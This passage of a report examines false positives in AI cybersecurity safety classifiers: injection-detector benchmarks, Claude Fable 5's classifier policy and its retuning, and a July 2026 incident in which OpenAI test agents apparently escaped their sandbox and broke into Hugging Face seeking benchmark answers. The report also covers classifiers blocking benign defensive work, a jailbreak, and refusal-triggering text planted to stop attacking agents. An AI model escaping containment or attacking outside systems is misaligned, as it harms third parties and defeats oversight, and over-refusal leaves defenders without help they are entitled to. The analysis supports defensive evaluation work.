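Li and Liu describe accuracy below 60% as close to random guessing, but three of the detectors did much worse, flagging almost every sentence in NotInject. Those three also flagged about two thirds or more of the ordinary text, so trigger words explain only part of their errors. Prompt Guard may have done badly because its injection label covers any instruction inside a document, and many ordinary prompts are instructions. ProtectAI v2 shows the effect of trigger words most clearly, with a false positive rate three times as high on NotInject as on ordinary text. Llama Guard 3 did best on NotInject but missed most of the attacks.

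InjecGuard is the researchers' own detector. They first added examples of injections hidden in documents such as emails, log files and tables to its training data. The detector caught more attacks, but its false positive rate on NotInject rose from 25% to 36%. To correct this, they ran each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary through the detector separately and noted which ones it classified as attacks. They had GPT-4o mini write 1,000 harmless sentences containing those tokens, then retrained the detector from scratch. The false positive rate fell to 13%, and the detector caught slightly more attacks than before.

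The weakness is that the same model wrote the new training sentences and the test, following the same kind of recipe. Newer results suggest the improvement did not carry over to other text. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen detectors on ordinary documents and on the outputs of software tools that agents use. One of them, PIGuard, gave the same scores as InjecGuard on every input and flagged 29.5% of the harmless outputs in one set of agent tasks, including a message that said only that a password had been updated.

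The ordinary documents Liu tested are closer to threat intelligence, because a third of them are README files, which explain how to install and run software. ProtectAI v2 flagged 3.8% of all the samples, but only 0.5% of the web pages and 1.2% of the emails, so it must have flagged roughly 10% of the README files. Liu left two other detectors out of the main results because they flagged every harmless README file. They appear to be the Deepset and Fmops detectors that did badly on NotInject.

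Some newer detectors do much better. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged at most 0.3% of the ordinary documents, and Horizon-Labs, a detector trained on the kind of input agents receive, flagged 1.1%. Low rates on ordinary text do not guarantee low rates on other inputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 66.9% of the tool outputs in a second set of agent tasks. Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs that resemble its training data.

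General safety classifiers can also react to trigger words. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the guard model Granite flagged 1.8% of NotInject sentences with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from zero to 3.5%, and two other guard models flagged none. A report on injection attacks could contain dozens of trigger words, but the NotInject sentences are too short to show whether the rate would keep rising.

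Training on harmless texts that resemble attacks can reduce false alarms. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) examines probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of the text. Standard probes flagged 92% to 98% of harmless texts formatted like injections. Adding such texts to the training data lowered this to 3% to 16% in applications the probes had seen during training. A developer could presumably do the same with threat reports that quote attacks. None of these tests includes such reports, so the size of the problem for analysts is still unknown.

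### What each test counts as benign

These error rates are hard to compare because the developers had different reasons for calling an item benign.

| Test | Benign items | Reason for calling them benign |
|---|---|---|
| Student competition | 2,390 requests | Defenders sent them |
| CyberSecEval 2 | 750 borderline prompts | The developers wrote them to be harmless |
| CyberDualEval | 430 explanations of flaws | The researchers classed all explanations as safe |
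| CyberDualEval | 157 proofs of concept | Experts judged that an attacker would still have much to do |
| CyberSOCEval | 1,197 questions | Analysts do this work, though nobody counted refusals |
| NotInject | 339 sentences | A language model wrote them, and people checked them |
| Liu's tool outputs | 1,872 outputs | Nobody had placed an attack in the data |

A request can count as benign in one test and risky in another. The student's request for a program to try default passwords across a network counts as benign in the competition data because of who was asking. It might well count as risky if judged, as in CyberDualEval, by how useful the program would be to an attacker. Even experts who apply the same scale disagree. When Saebo and colleagues compared pairs of expert ratings, one expert rated the proof of concept safe and the other rated it risky in about 18% of cases.

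A test's definition of a false refusal can also differ from the developer's. If OpenAI and Anthropic decided to block all proofs of concept for ordinary users, the 157 refusals reflect that policy or a deliberate safety margin, not mistakes by the filter, though the policy may still be too strict. Blocking half of all requests to explain a flaw is harder to defend, because a company's own programmers need those explanations to fix their code.

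The most useful benign set for a pretraining filter would be whole documents that contain attack details and that reviewers have decided to keep. NotInject is little help because it is mostly short queries like those a user would type. Liu's samples are closer in form, since they are documents and tool outputs without a user's request, but the detectors targeted injections rather than dangerous knowledge about hacking. The 45 reports behind CyberSOCEval, which CrowdStrike and government agencies wrote for defenders, would be a better start. A developer could run a filter over them and count how many it removes.

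## Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with safety classifiers that send many questions about hacking to an older model. The company later retuned the classifiers several times and published the rules behind them, so outsiders can compare what Anthropic intended to block with some evidence of what it did block.

Anthropic also offers the same underlying model without the cybersecurity classifiers, under the name Claude Mythos 5, to a small group of organizations that defend important software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) ranks Mythos 5 above every other model, and above all but the most skilled human experts, at finding and exploiting software flaws. The two versions have identical weights, so if Mythos reliably answers a request that Fable doesn't, the request has almost certainly triggered a safeguard.

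### A probe, a classifier and a fallback

Anthropic (2026) explains the mechanism in the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. A probe screens all traffic by reading Fable's internal activity. It passes suspicious conversations to a second classifier, a separate language model. The combined outputs of the probe and this classifier determine whether the system blocks the conversation.

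A harmless request is therefore blocked only if both stages flag it. In a hypothetical example, the probe escalates 10% of harmless security questions and the second classifier blocks 20% of those, so the false positive rate is 2%. Requiring both stages to flag a request also lowers recall. If the probe escalates 98% of harmful requests and the second classifier blocks 95% of those, the system catches about 93%. A developer would normally set the probe to escalate readily, because the second classifier can correct a false alarm but cannot catch a harmful request that the probe doesn't escalate.

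To train the classifiers, Anthropic collected harmful exchanges and altered them to resemble jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. It then added attacks from automated testing systems and gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent. The description does not cover the harmless examples, so it is unclear whether the training data included any threat reports.

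10a Labs, one of the outside testers, found that the classifiers responded to the overall pattern of an operation once enough of its parts appeared together, not just to risky keywords. In ExploitBench, where a model tries to build exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after 27 turns on average. Responding to patterns should make them less likely than a keyword detector to flag a text for a single quoted command. However, an advisory like the one on Medusa describes every stage of an intrusion within a few pages, so it contains much of the same pattern.

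After a block in the web, desktop and mobile apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the app notifies the user. Developers who connect their own software to Fable get a refusal with a category code by default, but they can switch on the fallback to Opus 4.8. A security team that processes threat reports automatically could lose some of them if its code doesn't handle these refusals.

In its launch post, Anthropic argues that an answer from Opus 4.8 is far better than a refusal. That is true of most reading tasks, but Opus 4.8 has its own cybersecurity safeguards, as its refusals in CyberDualEval showed. Fable 5's classifiers could therefore flag an analyst's request, and Opus 4.8 could then refuse it.

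### Four categories of use

In a later post about the classifiers, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity work into four categories. Two of them contain "dual-use" work, which can help both attackers and defenders.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing or improving malware, evading antivirus software, stealing data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, finding flaws that other models miss | Block until Anthropic can better control who has access |
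| Low-risk dual use | Open-source intelligence, scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Log analysis, threat hunting, incident response, malware reverse engineering, high-level descriptions of attacks | Allow |

Most everyday threat intelligence work fits the benign category. Explaining a malware sample is reverse engineering, or working out what a program does without its source code. Extracting indicators and matching a report to ATT&CK techniques resemble the benign work of a security operations center, the team that monitors an organization's network. Writing a detection rule is close to configuring a firewall or intrusion detection system, which Anthropic also lists as benign. By Anthropic's account, blocks on this work are likely to be false positives.

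The categories describe what people do, so the same technique can appear in both prohibited and benign uses. For example, living off the land (attacking with tools already on the victim's machine) is prohibited, while searching logs for an intruder who did it is benign. A classifier can distinguish the two only if it identifies whose actions the text describes.

Detailed reports are harder to place in these categories. The benign list includes "high-level descriptions of cyber activity", but none of the four categories explicitly covers low-level ones, such as the pages of commands in the Medusa appendix. A request to summarize that appendix could count as incident response or threat hunting, but the classifier would have to infer that. Requests to reverse engineer malware are also hard to distinguish from requests to improve it when both begin with the same pasted code.

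Threat intelligence analysts trace the servers a group uses and read the forums where criminals sell stolen logins. Anthropic classes this kind of open-source intelligence, including dark web research, as low-risk dual use rather than benign, so the classifiers deliberately block much of it.

### Why Anthropic widened the safety margin

Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much larger safety margin than any earlier model, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic expected many more false positives and accepted them so that it could release the model's other capabilities widely.

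A wide margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks get only one kind of request past the classifiers. If the classifiers block a wide range of probably harmless requests, a minor jailbreak may let through only some of those.

Suppose a classifier rates each request from 0 to 100 for danger, and the developer lowers the blocking threshold from 60 to 30. The system now also blocks every request that scores between 30 and 60, whether harmful or harmless. Moving the threshold can only trade missed harmful requests for blocked harmless ones, or the reverse. To reduce both errors, the developer has to improve the scores, for example by giving the classifier better rules or training data.

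The stricter system gave more protection. In Anthropic's tests, an automated attacker completed 5% of short hacking tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% with Opus 4.8 and 73% with Opus 4.7, each with its own safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, still found a jailbreak in a few hours that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. These tests covered the whole system, so it is unclear from them how much of the protection came from the wider margin.

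### The update of June 30

Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

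Anthropic tested other models on the same material. Several weaker ones, including Opus 4.8, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. The company concluded that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work within the safety margin. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and announced it on June 30, the day the government lifted the controls.

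Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag more benign requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but did not publish the size of the increase. Debugging, like searching for vulnerabilities, means reading code for mistakes, so a classifier trained to stop vulnerability searches is likely to catch some debugging too.

The extra errors probably affect programmers more than people who read threat reports. But the episode shows that a developer's list of benign uses does not determine what its classifier will block, because Anthropic extended the block to a technique that it judged gave attackers nothing unusual.

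### The case for the trade

Anthropic's main argument for strict classifiers is that they let most people use a better model sooner. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) makes this argument for biology, where Anthropic at first blocked almost every question. Waiting for better classifiers would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months, with no benefit to users in other fields.

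Some of the company's defenders argue that the public was never going to get Mythos without safeguards, so the alternative to Fable was Opus for every request. On this view, an analyst who gets an answer from Opus 4.8 is no worse off than before the launch, and is better off whenever Fable answers.

The argument is a strong defense of the release, at least for people using the apps, but a weaker one for people who get an error instead of a fallback. It also does not show that blocking log analysis prevents any attacks, or that the margin had to be as wide as it was. Both depend on how many attacks and how much defensive work the classifiers stop, which Anthropic's early figures do not separate.

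### Under 5% of sessions

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure counts both correct and mistaken triggers, so it does not give the false positive rate. It also combines the cybersecurity classifiers with those for biology, chemistry and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model).

A bigger problem is that the denominator includes all sessions, even those in which people wrote emails or planned holidays. If 3% of sessions involved security work and the classifiers interrupted every one of them, those interruptions would add only three percentage points to the overall rate. The reported figure is therefore compatible with the classifiers interrupting analysts very rarely or very often.

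A session with one block also counts the same as a session with fifty. The figure predates the June 30 update, so it does not include the additional false alarms in coding and debugging.

Reports from security professionals point to a real problem but don't show how common it is. SC Media describes public complaints from researchers about blocked benign tasks, and names Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force security group. Anthropic deliberately blocks some kinds of offensive research, so a complaint from that field may be about the policy rather than a classifier error. People whose requests go through also have little reason to post about it.

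According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, several independent organizations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. The fallback rate reached 100% on the ProgramBench benchmark, and a score from such a test reflects Opus's performance at least as much as Fable's.

### A test with 120 academic questions

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* counts how many of 120 harmless questions Fable's classifiers blocked. The questions came from MMLU, a widely used collection of academic multiple-choice questions, with 15 from each of eight subjects. A script sent each question separately through Claude Code and asked for only the letter of the answer. Fable's classifiers blocked 43 of the questions, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

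| Subject | Blocked by Fable 5's classifiers |
|---|---:|
| High school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

The overall rate of 36% depends on the choice of subjects. All 43 blocks were in biology, chemistry and medicine, so a test with more questions on philosophy would have produced a lower rate. The results by subject are more informative. The classifiers blocked high school biology more often than virology.

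The computer security result is encouraging, but 15 questions are too few to establish a low error rate. A classifier that blocked 18% of such questions would still let all 15 through about one time in twenty, so the true rate could be close to 20%. The test also used the first 15 questions in the file, not a random sample, which adds to the uncertainty.

These questions are also much easier for a classifier to handle than a threat report. Textbook knowledge is on Anthropic's benign list, and, as in CyberSOCEval, the model only had to reply with a letter. The test suggests that Fable's classifiers do not react to every mention of computer security, but it provides little evidence of how they would treat a request to explain a malware sample or turn the Medusa appendix into a detection rule.

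Each block appeared as an error message about Anthropic's Usage Policy, with no answer from Opus 4.8. When several AI agents share a job, one such error could stop the whole job. Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time, so the same questions might give different results a week later.

### Refusals by the model itself

Anthropic measured far lower refusal rates in its own test of sensitive but acceptable prompts, which covers 16 policy areas and seven languages. Fable 5 refused 0.01% of the prompts through the developer interface and 0.49% on claude.ai. Mythos 5, tested without the additional safeguards, refused 0.03%.

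Those numbers are consistent with the 43 blocks. Anthropic tested Fable with its classifiers and model switching turned on, and counted the prompts that the model declined to engage with. If the classifiers sent a prompt to Opus 4.8 and Opus answered, the test presumably did not record a refusal. The test can therefore miss classifier blocks that an analyst using Fable would notice.

The Mythos result better reflects the model's own behavior, because no fallback can hide a refusal there. The model refused only 0.03% of these benign requests, though that average covers many subjects besides security. In CyberDualEval, providers' filters also caused nearly all of the closed models' refusals. But GPT-5.6 Sol's resistance to OpenAI's advanced security tasks came mostly from the model itself.

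Most of Fable's false refusals of defensive work probably come from the classifiers. These refusals are therefore easier to fix, as Anthropic's work on the biology classifier shows.

### Rewriting the biology rules

The day after the launch, asking "What is protein?" sent a user to Opus 4.8, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. Fable answered the question normally soon afterward, but the broader problem lasted until August 7, when Anthropic replaced the biology classifier.

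Anthropic first rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the written rules about what to block and what to allow, to describe benign uses in detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, then used the revised rules to produce new training data. After retraining the classifier on this data, it checked that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%.

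This is the clearest evidence that better rules can remove most of a classifier's false alarms. The old rule covered nearly the whole subject, so it flagged questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork, which the new rules could explicitly exempt. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so professional researchers gained much less than students and patients did.

The 85% drop covers all biology fallbacks, including correct ones, so the drop in false positives may differ. If the new classifier caught as many harmful and dual-use requests as the old one, false positives must have fallen by more than 85%. If it missed more of them, part of the drop came from weaker protection. Anthropic published no before-and-after recall figure that would show whether it missed more.

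The cybersecurity classifiers probably had less room to improve. Judging by the 15 MMLU questions, they already let basic computer security questions through, whereas the biology classifier blocked every high school question in the test. The remaining errors in security are more likely to involve material that resembles an attack. An exemption for published threat reports would be easy to write, but the classifier would still have to judge the request, because an attacker could paste in a report and ask for working code based on it.

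### Versions 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic also changed the cybersecurity rules when it released Fable 5.1 on September 1. The new version lets users search for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to examine because they often lack the source. Anthropic had already made this exception for Claude Opus 5 in July.

Malware analysts may gain little from it. Malware usually reaches them as a compiled program, which they have to reverse engineer much as someone looking for a flaw would. Anthropic lists malware reverse engineering as benign, but a classifier that blocks searching compiled programs for flaws could easily block malware analysis too.

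For the Fable 5.1 *System Card* (2026), Anthropic sampled security-related traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8, had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions, and checked which of them each set of classifiers would block. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's, but more than those of Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5. They also reached the top of the scale on a separate test of harmful requests, so blocking fewer defensive sessions does not appear to have reduced recall on that test.

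Real traffic is a much better basis for such a test than invented prompts, but the result depends on which sessions are classed as "purely defensive". If the grading model misclassified a discussion of a threat report as offensive work, that session would drop out of the benign set, and a block on it would not count as an error. A language model grading another language model's decisions may well make the same mistakes. The company names incident response and secure coding among the tasks that improved, but not malware analysis or threat hunting.

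The probe escalated traffic that looked suspicious, according to the June system card, but anything related to cybersecurity, according to the September one. If that reflects a real change and not just looser wording, nearly every threat report now reaches the second classifier, and the false positive rate depends mostly on how accurately that classifier judges the text.

Fable 5.2 followed on November 9. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports Anthropic's early results from claude.ai, Claude Code and Cowork, its tool for office tasks. Compared with Fable 5.1, blocks fell by about 55% overall, 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

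If that is right, the 60% drop in blocks implies that version 5.1's precision was at most 40%. Suppose 5.1 blocked 100 cybersecurity requests, and 5.2 blocks 40 of the same 100 and no others. If both versions stop every harmful request, at most 40 of the 100 were harmful, so at least 60 of 5.1's blocks were unnecessary. If any of the 100 were harmful, false positives fell by more than 60%.

| Harmful requests among the 100 | Wrongly blocked by 5.1 | Wrongly blocked by 5.2 | Drop in false positives |
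|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 90 | 30 | 67% |
| 25 | 75 | 15 | 80% |
| 40 | 60 | 0 | 100% |

This calculation assumes that users sent similar requests to both versions and that Anthropic's policy stayed the same. If the company decided to allow some work that it used to block, the earlier blocks were deliberate, though many would still count as false positives under the newer policy. Precision can also be low even when the false positive rate is modest, because harmless security requests probably far outnumber harmful ones.

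None of these comparisons gives the share of an analyst's requests that Fable still blocks. A 60% drop could take that share from 50% to 20% or from 5% to 2%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) still describes the cybersecurity safeguards as strong, and directs organizations that need more access to apply for Mythos through its Cyber Verification Program.

Each remaining block has also become worse for the user. Fable 5.2 sends flagged biology requests to Opus 5 but still sends flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, as in June, probably because Opus 5 is much better at hacking. In Anthropic's tests on the Firefox browser, Opus 5 wrote a working exploit in 52.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. An analyst whose harmless question triggers the classifier in November therefore gets an answer from a model that Anthropic has since replaced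 twice, with Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

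## The Hugging Face investigation of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. When its security team asked commercial AI models to help analyze the attack, safeguards blocked much of the work. This was a real emergency, unlike the student competition. Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, before it knew whose models had attacked it, and a longer technical report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27.

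### What the agents left behind

The attackers were OpenAI models being tested on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which a model has to turn a software flaw into a working exploit. OpenAI was running an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol without the safeguards that customers get, to measure the models' maximum capabilities. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents escaped from their test environment, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the solutions, and broke into its production systems between July 11 and 13.

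Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. According to the company's explanation, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the agents had worked from a hijacked server elsewhere, and responders retrieved some of its logs while fighting off the attack. The responders then matched the logged actions to shell commands and to Hugging Face's own records.

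Much of this material was unreadable at first because the agents had split, compressed and encrypted what they sent. The technology company noze reports in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets.

Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident for security executives, writes in a post for SANS, a security training institute, that the logs were also full of distractions. Events were mixed with the agents' running commentary and with benchmark code that looked like rootkits (programs that hide an intruder's presence). The responders could not tell this code from real rootkits, so they rebuilt about a third of the company's infrastructure from clean copies. A classifier reading the same code in a prompt had little chance of telling the two apart if people who knew the systems couldn't.

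### What the responders asked for

To get help with the logs, the responders had to submit large volumes of real attack commands, exploit payloads (the code an attack runs on its target) and traces of the command-and-control channel the agents used to steer compromised machines. In its first report, Hugging Face says it wanted a timeline, indicators of compromise, a list of the credentials the agents had touched, and a way to tell real damage from decoys. In its later report, it adds payload decoding to that list.

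Most of this work appears on Anthropic's published list of benign uses, which its classifiers are supposed to allow.

| What the responders needed | Closest entry on Anthropic's benign list | Possible complication |
|---|---|---|
| A timeline of the attack | Log analysis, incident response | The log consists largely of attack commands |
| Indicators of compromise | Log analysis, threat hunting | None obvious |
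| A list of exposed credentials | Incident response | A thief would want the same list |
| Real damage separated from decoys | Incident response | Some harmless code looks like malware |
| Decoded payloads | Malware reverse engineering | The answer contains readable attack code |

Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) describes the blocked tasks as malware analysis and incident-response analysis, which match two entries on the list almost word for word. The blocks on Anthropic's models were therefore probably false positives under its own policy. The decoded payloads are the most debatable case, because a payload that the agents wrote to exploit a flaw is also an exploit, and Anthropic classes exploit development as high-risk dual use. Reading an exploit is different from developing one, but according to noze, Hugging Face found that the safeguards treated reverse-engineering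 an exploit the same as launching one.

### Which models refused

The July 16 report says only that the responders first tried "frontier models behind commercial APIs". *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* (James, 2026) identified them on July 24 as Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus, and Hugging Face confirmed this three days later. Hugging Face's second report, quoted in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), says the two models "refused a large part of that work". They must therefore have done some of it, but the available accounts do not list which tasks they did.

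Other reports describe the refusals more broadly. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent shows cost of US* (2026), a Reuters story, says that "leading US AI models" declined. Hugging Face first wrote of "providers" in the plural, so another company's models may have refused too. But *Hugging Face's Incident Report, Context Bombs, AI does Cryptanalysis*, from the newsletter tl;dr sec, whose author works at OpenAI, notes that the second report does not mention refusals by OpenAI models. The evidence therefore supports a claim only about Anthropic's models.

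It is also unclear whether the models refused the requests or a classifier blocked them. For Fable, a classifier is more likely because the underlying model rarely refuses benign requests. If the responders had switched on the fallback to Opus 4.8, a request could have failed at both models, but they may instead have tried Opus separately.

Anthropic had made Fable 5's classifiers stricter two weeks earlier, and Fable 5.1 improved incident response, among other tasks, in September. The responders' experience is therefore evidence about the strict early form of Fable 5, and a later version might handle the same logs better.

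### The switch to GLM-5.2

The responders turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI. They ran it on Hugging Face's own machines in a quantized version, which stores the model's parameters less precisely to save memory. Agents built on the model worked through the entire log, decoded most of the payloads, and helped with the timeline and the inventory of credentials. They also built an interface for browsing the results.

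The responders reproduced the agents' encryption key, which let them recover four times as many secrets as the simple search had. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the attackers' data, and the credentials in it, inside the company.

GLM-5.2's success shows that a model could do the work, so the refusals denied the responders useful help. It does not show that GLM-5.2 is better at recognizing a defender, because a model that rarely refuses anything would have helped the responders just as readily. Such a model would also help an attacker who pasted in the same payloads.

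### Did the refusals delay the response?

Lee calls the refusals "response friction" and says the responders had to change models during the incident. The switch must have taken some time, but neither Lee nor Hugging Face's first report gives a figure.

The agents' last recorded action was on the afternoon of July 13, and Hugging Face had described its reconstruction of the attack by July 16. If the responders began the analysis after the attack ended, the refusals, the change of model and the analysis with GLM-5.2 all happened within about three days, so the refusals can account for only part of that time.

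The refusals probably did not prolong the attack. Hugging Face describes GLM-5.2's job as forensic analysis, or reconstructing what had happened, although the AsiaOne headline credits Chinese AI with "stopping" the agent. According to noze, the agents' activity ended after the security team cut their network access. A separate system, in which language models sort security alerts, did help detect the break-in, but Hugging Face reports no refusals there.

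The more serious delay came earlier and was unrelated to refusals. According to noze, several of Hugging Face's monitoring tools detected signs of the attack, but nobody gave the alerts high enough priority to connect them while the agents were active. Much of the attack took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

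James reports another delay, of ten days, before OpenAI told Hugging Face that OpenAI's models were responsible. OpenAI had investigated alerts in its research environment on June 27 and July 5, before the break-in. OpenAI says that another alert on July 19 led it to discover the connection with Hugging Face on July 20, and that it told the company the same day. The accounts are roughly compatible, because the ten days run from the weekend of the attack, not from OpenAI's discovery. Hugging Face was waiting to learn who the attacker was, and a more cooperative model would not necessarily have found that in the logs.

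### The argument over safeguards

Critics quickly took the incident as proof that safeguards put defenders at a disadvantage. In *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) calls it the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is making software harder to secure. Clement Delangue, co-founder of Hugging Face, wrote that all defenders need more powerful models without restrictions. His company sells services around open models, so he has a commercial interest in that conclusion, though he may well be right about the problem.

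Hugging Face's own report is more cautious. It says the experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and that the company was passing its feedback to the providers. It recommends having a capable model ready to run on one's own machines before an incident.

AsiaOne also reports that attackers in recent breaches had got models to help by posing as defenders, which gives AI companies reason to distrust users who claim to be investigating an attack. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, argued that companies should change who gets access instead of dropping the safeguards. By then, OpenAI had given Hugging Face access through its program for trusted users. Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about whether safeguards were hindering security work.

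The critics' comparison between a restricted defender and an unrestricted attacker is only partly fair to the safeguards. Hugging Face did not know which model had attacked it when it first made the comparison. The attacking models turned out to be unrestricted because OpenAI had removed their restrictions for a test, and no outsider had bypassed them. As SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026) points out, OpenAI had loosened the same kind of safeguard that later blocked the investigation. The incident therefore shows that safeguards can obstruct defenders, but not that they fail to stop attackers. Criminals can still avoid them by using an open-weight model, possibly GLM-5.2 itself.

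### What OpenAI's safeguards would have caught

OpenAI reports that the safeguards in its commercial products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. It bases this on three findings, which have different implications for defenders.

OpenAI's classifiers would have flagged the models' high-risk answers in ExploitGym. This is unsurprising, since the benchmark requires working exploits, which those classifiers are designed to block. OpenAI had turned them off for the same reason. The result provides little evidence about whether they could recognize a break-in during a more ordinary task.

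OpenAI also tested auto-review, in which another model checks an agent's riskier actions before the agent takes them. In early experiments on recordings of the incident, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recording. This is better evidence because the reviewer judged what the agents actually did.

In a test built after the incident, OpenAI gave models the instructions and surrounding software of Codex, its programming tool. With these, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of its previous level. Because this changes what a model tries to do, not what a user may ask about, it need not hinder someone reading logs.

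These claims are all about catching or preventing harmful behavior, and OpenAI does not report how often the same safeguards would flag harmless work. That rate matters because a classifier that blocked every mention of an exploit would also have caught the attack. To compare correct detections with false alarms, OpenAI could run its classifiers on both the agents' actions and the responders' requests about those actions. Hugging Face's logs would be an unusually good test set for this.

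### How one command can get two correct verdicts

According to noze, the agents' first command on the hijacked server included `cat /proc/self/mountinfo`, which lists the file systems attached to a machine. A safeguard is right to stop an agent from running this on a server it has just broken into, but it produces a false positive if it also blocks a responder who pastes the same line into a prompt and asks what the intruder was looking for.

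It is often possible to tell the two cases apart without knowing who the user is. The agent was about to run the command, whereas the responder's model was only reading about it and would have answered with a timeline. A classifier that reacts to commands anywhere in a conversation can't use this distinction, but Auto-review can because it checks the agent's next action.

The credentials are a harder problem because a thief could log in with the same complete list that a responder wants so that the company can cancel them. The log, the request and the answer could be identical in both cases. Only evidence about the user, or about who owns the systems, could distinguish the responder from the thief.

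Security products also have to detect attacks, but their setting makes this easier. Elastic, which makes monitoring software, matched each stage of the attack to rules that detect such behavior in records of what programs are doing on a customer's machines. A match in those records suggests that the behavior has happened, whereas a match in a prompt may only mean that someone is asking about it.

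tl;dr sec describes an experiment in which the security firm Tracebit used this weakness of AI safeguards for defense, planting text designed to trigger refusals inside fake passwords and keys on a simulated network. Five models attacked the network in 152 runs. Finding one piece of planted text cut their average rate of gaining administrator access from 57% to 5%. Opus 4.8's success rate fell from 93% to zero.

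Opus 4.8 carried out most of the simulated attacks until it came across the planted text. The text that worked on Western models was about sensitive biology, so the safeguards stopped an attack by reacting to material unrelated to the hacking. An attacker could presumably also use this method against defenders, by leaving such text in a victim's logs so that the responders' model refuses to read them.

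### Why the case gives no refusal rate

Neither Hugging Face's July 16 report nor the published accounts of its second report include the number of requests the responders sent or the number the safeguards blocked. "A large part" of the work could mean hundreds of blocked requests or a handful of very long ones.

The 17,600 actions cannot replace the missing number, because a single request may have contained many of them. Suppose a classifier has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each command, independently of the others, and the safeguards block any request with a flagged command. They would block 1% of requests if the responders sent each command separately, but about 63% if they sent 100 commands at a time. Real classifiers weigh the whole text instead of checking each line independently, but the number of commands per request could still greatly affect how many requests are blocked. Similarly,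 a filter that rejects a whole document because of one passage may be more likely to reject a long report that quotes many commands.

Like the public complaints about Fable 5, the case is self-selected, since Hugging Face wrote about the refusals because they were an unexpected obstacle.

The responders' logs were also harder to judge than a published report would be, because they contained live credentials and complete payloads. *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, Hugging Face's public replay of the attack, shows the techniques as they happened but removes or replaces the credentials, server names and indicators. A safeguard could reasonably treat the two differently, so the July refusals don't show whether Fable or Opus would have summarized the public version.

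## Verified access, content-based rules and self-hosted models

When a defender and an attacker send identical requests, a company can tell them apart only with evidence about who is asking. Anthropic and OpenAI now check who their users are to get this evidence. Two other remedies for false refusals do not depend on identity. A developer can write better rules about the content of requests, or a security team can run its own model and decide what the model may do.

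### Proving who is asking

Anthropic launched its Cyber Verification Program in April 2026 and expanded it in October. In *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that the safeguards on its public models "block most cyber work". Approved users get fewer blocks. Threat intelligence analysts would normally need the lowest of the three tiers, Defense Access. Red Team Access is for organizations that attack systems with permission, and Specialized Access is for those that test critical systems such as power grids.

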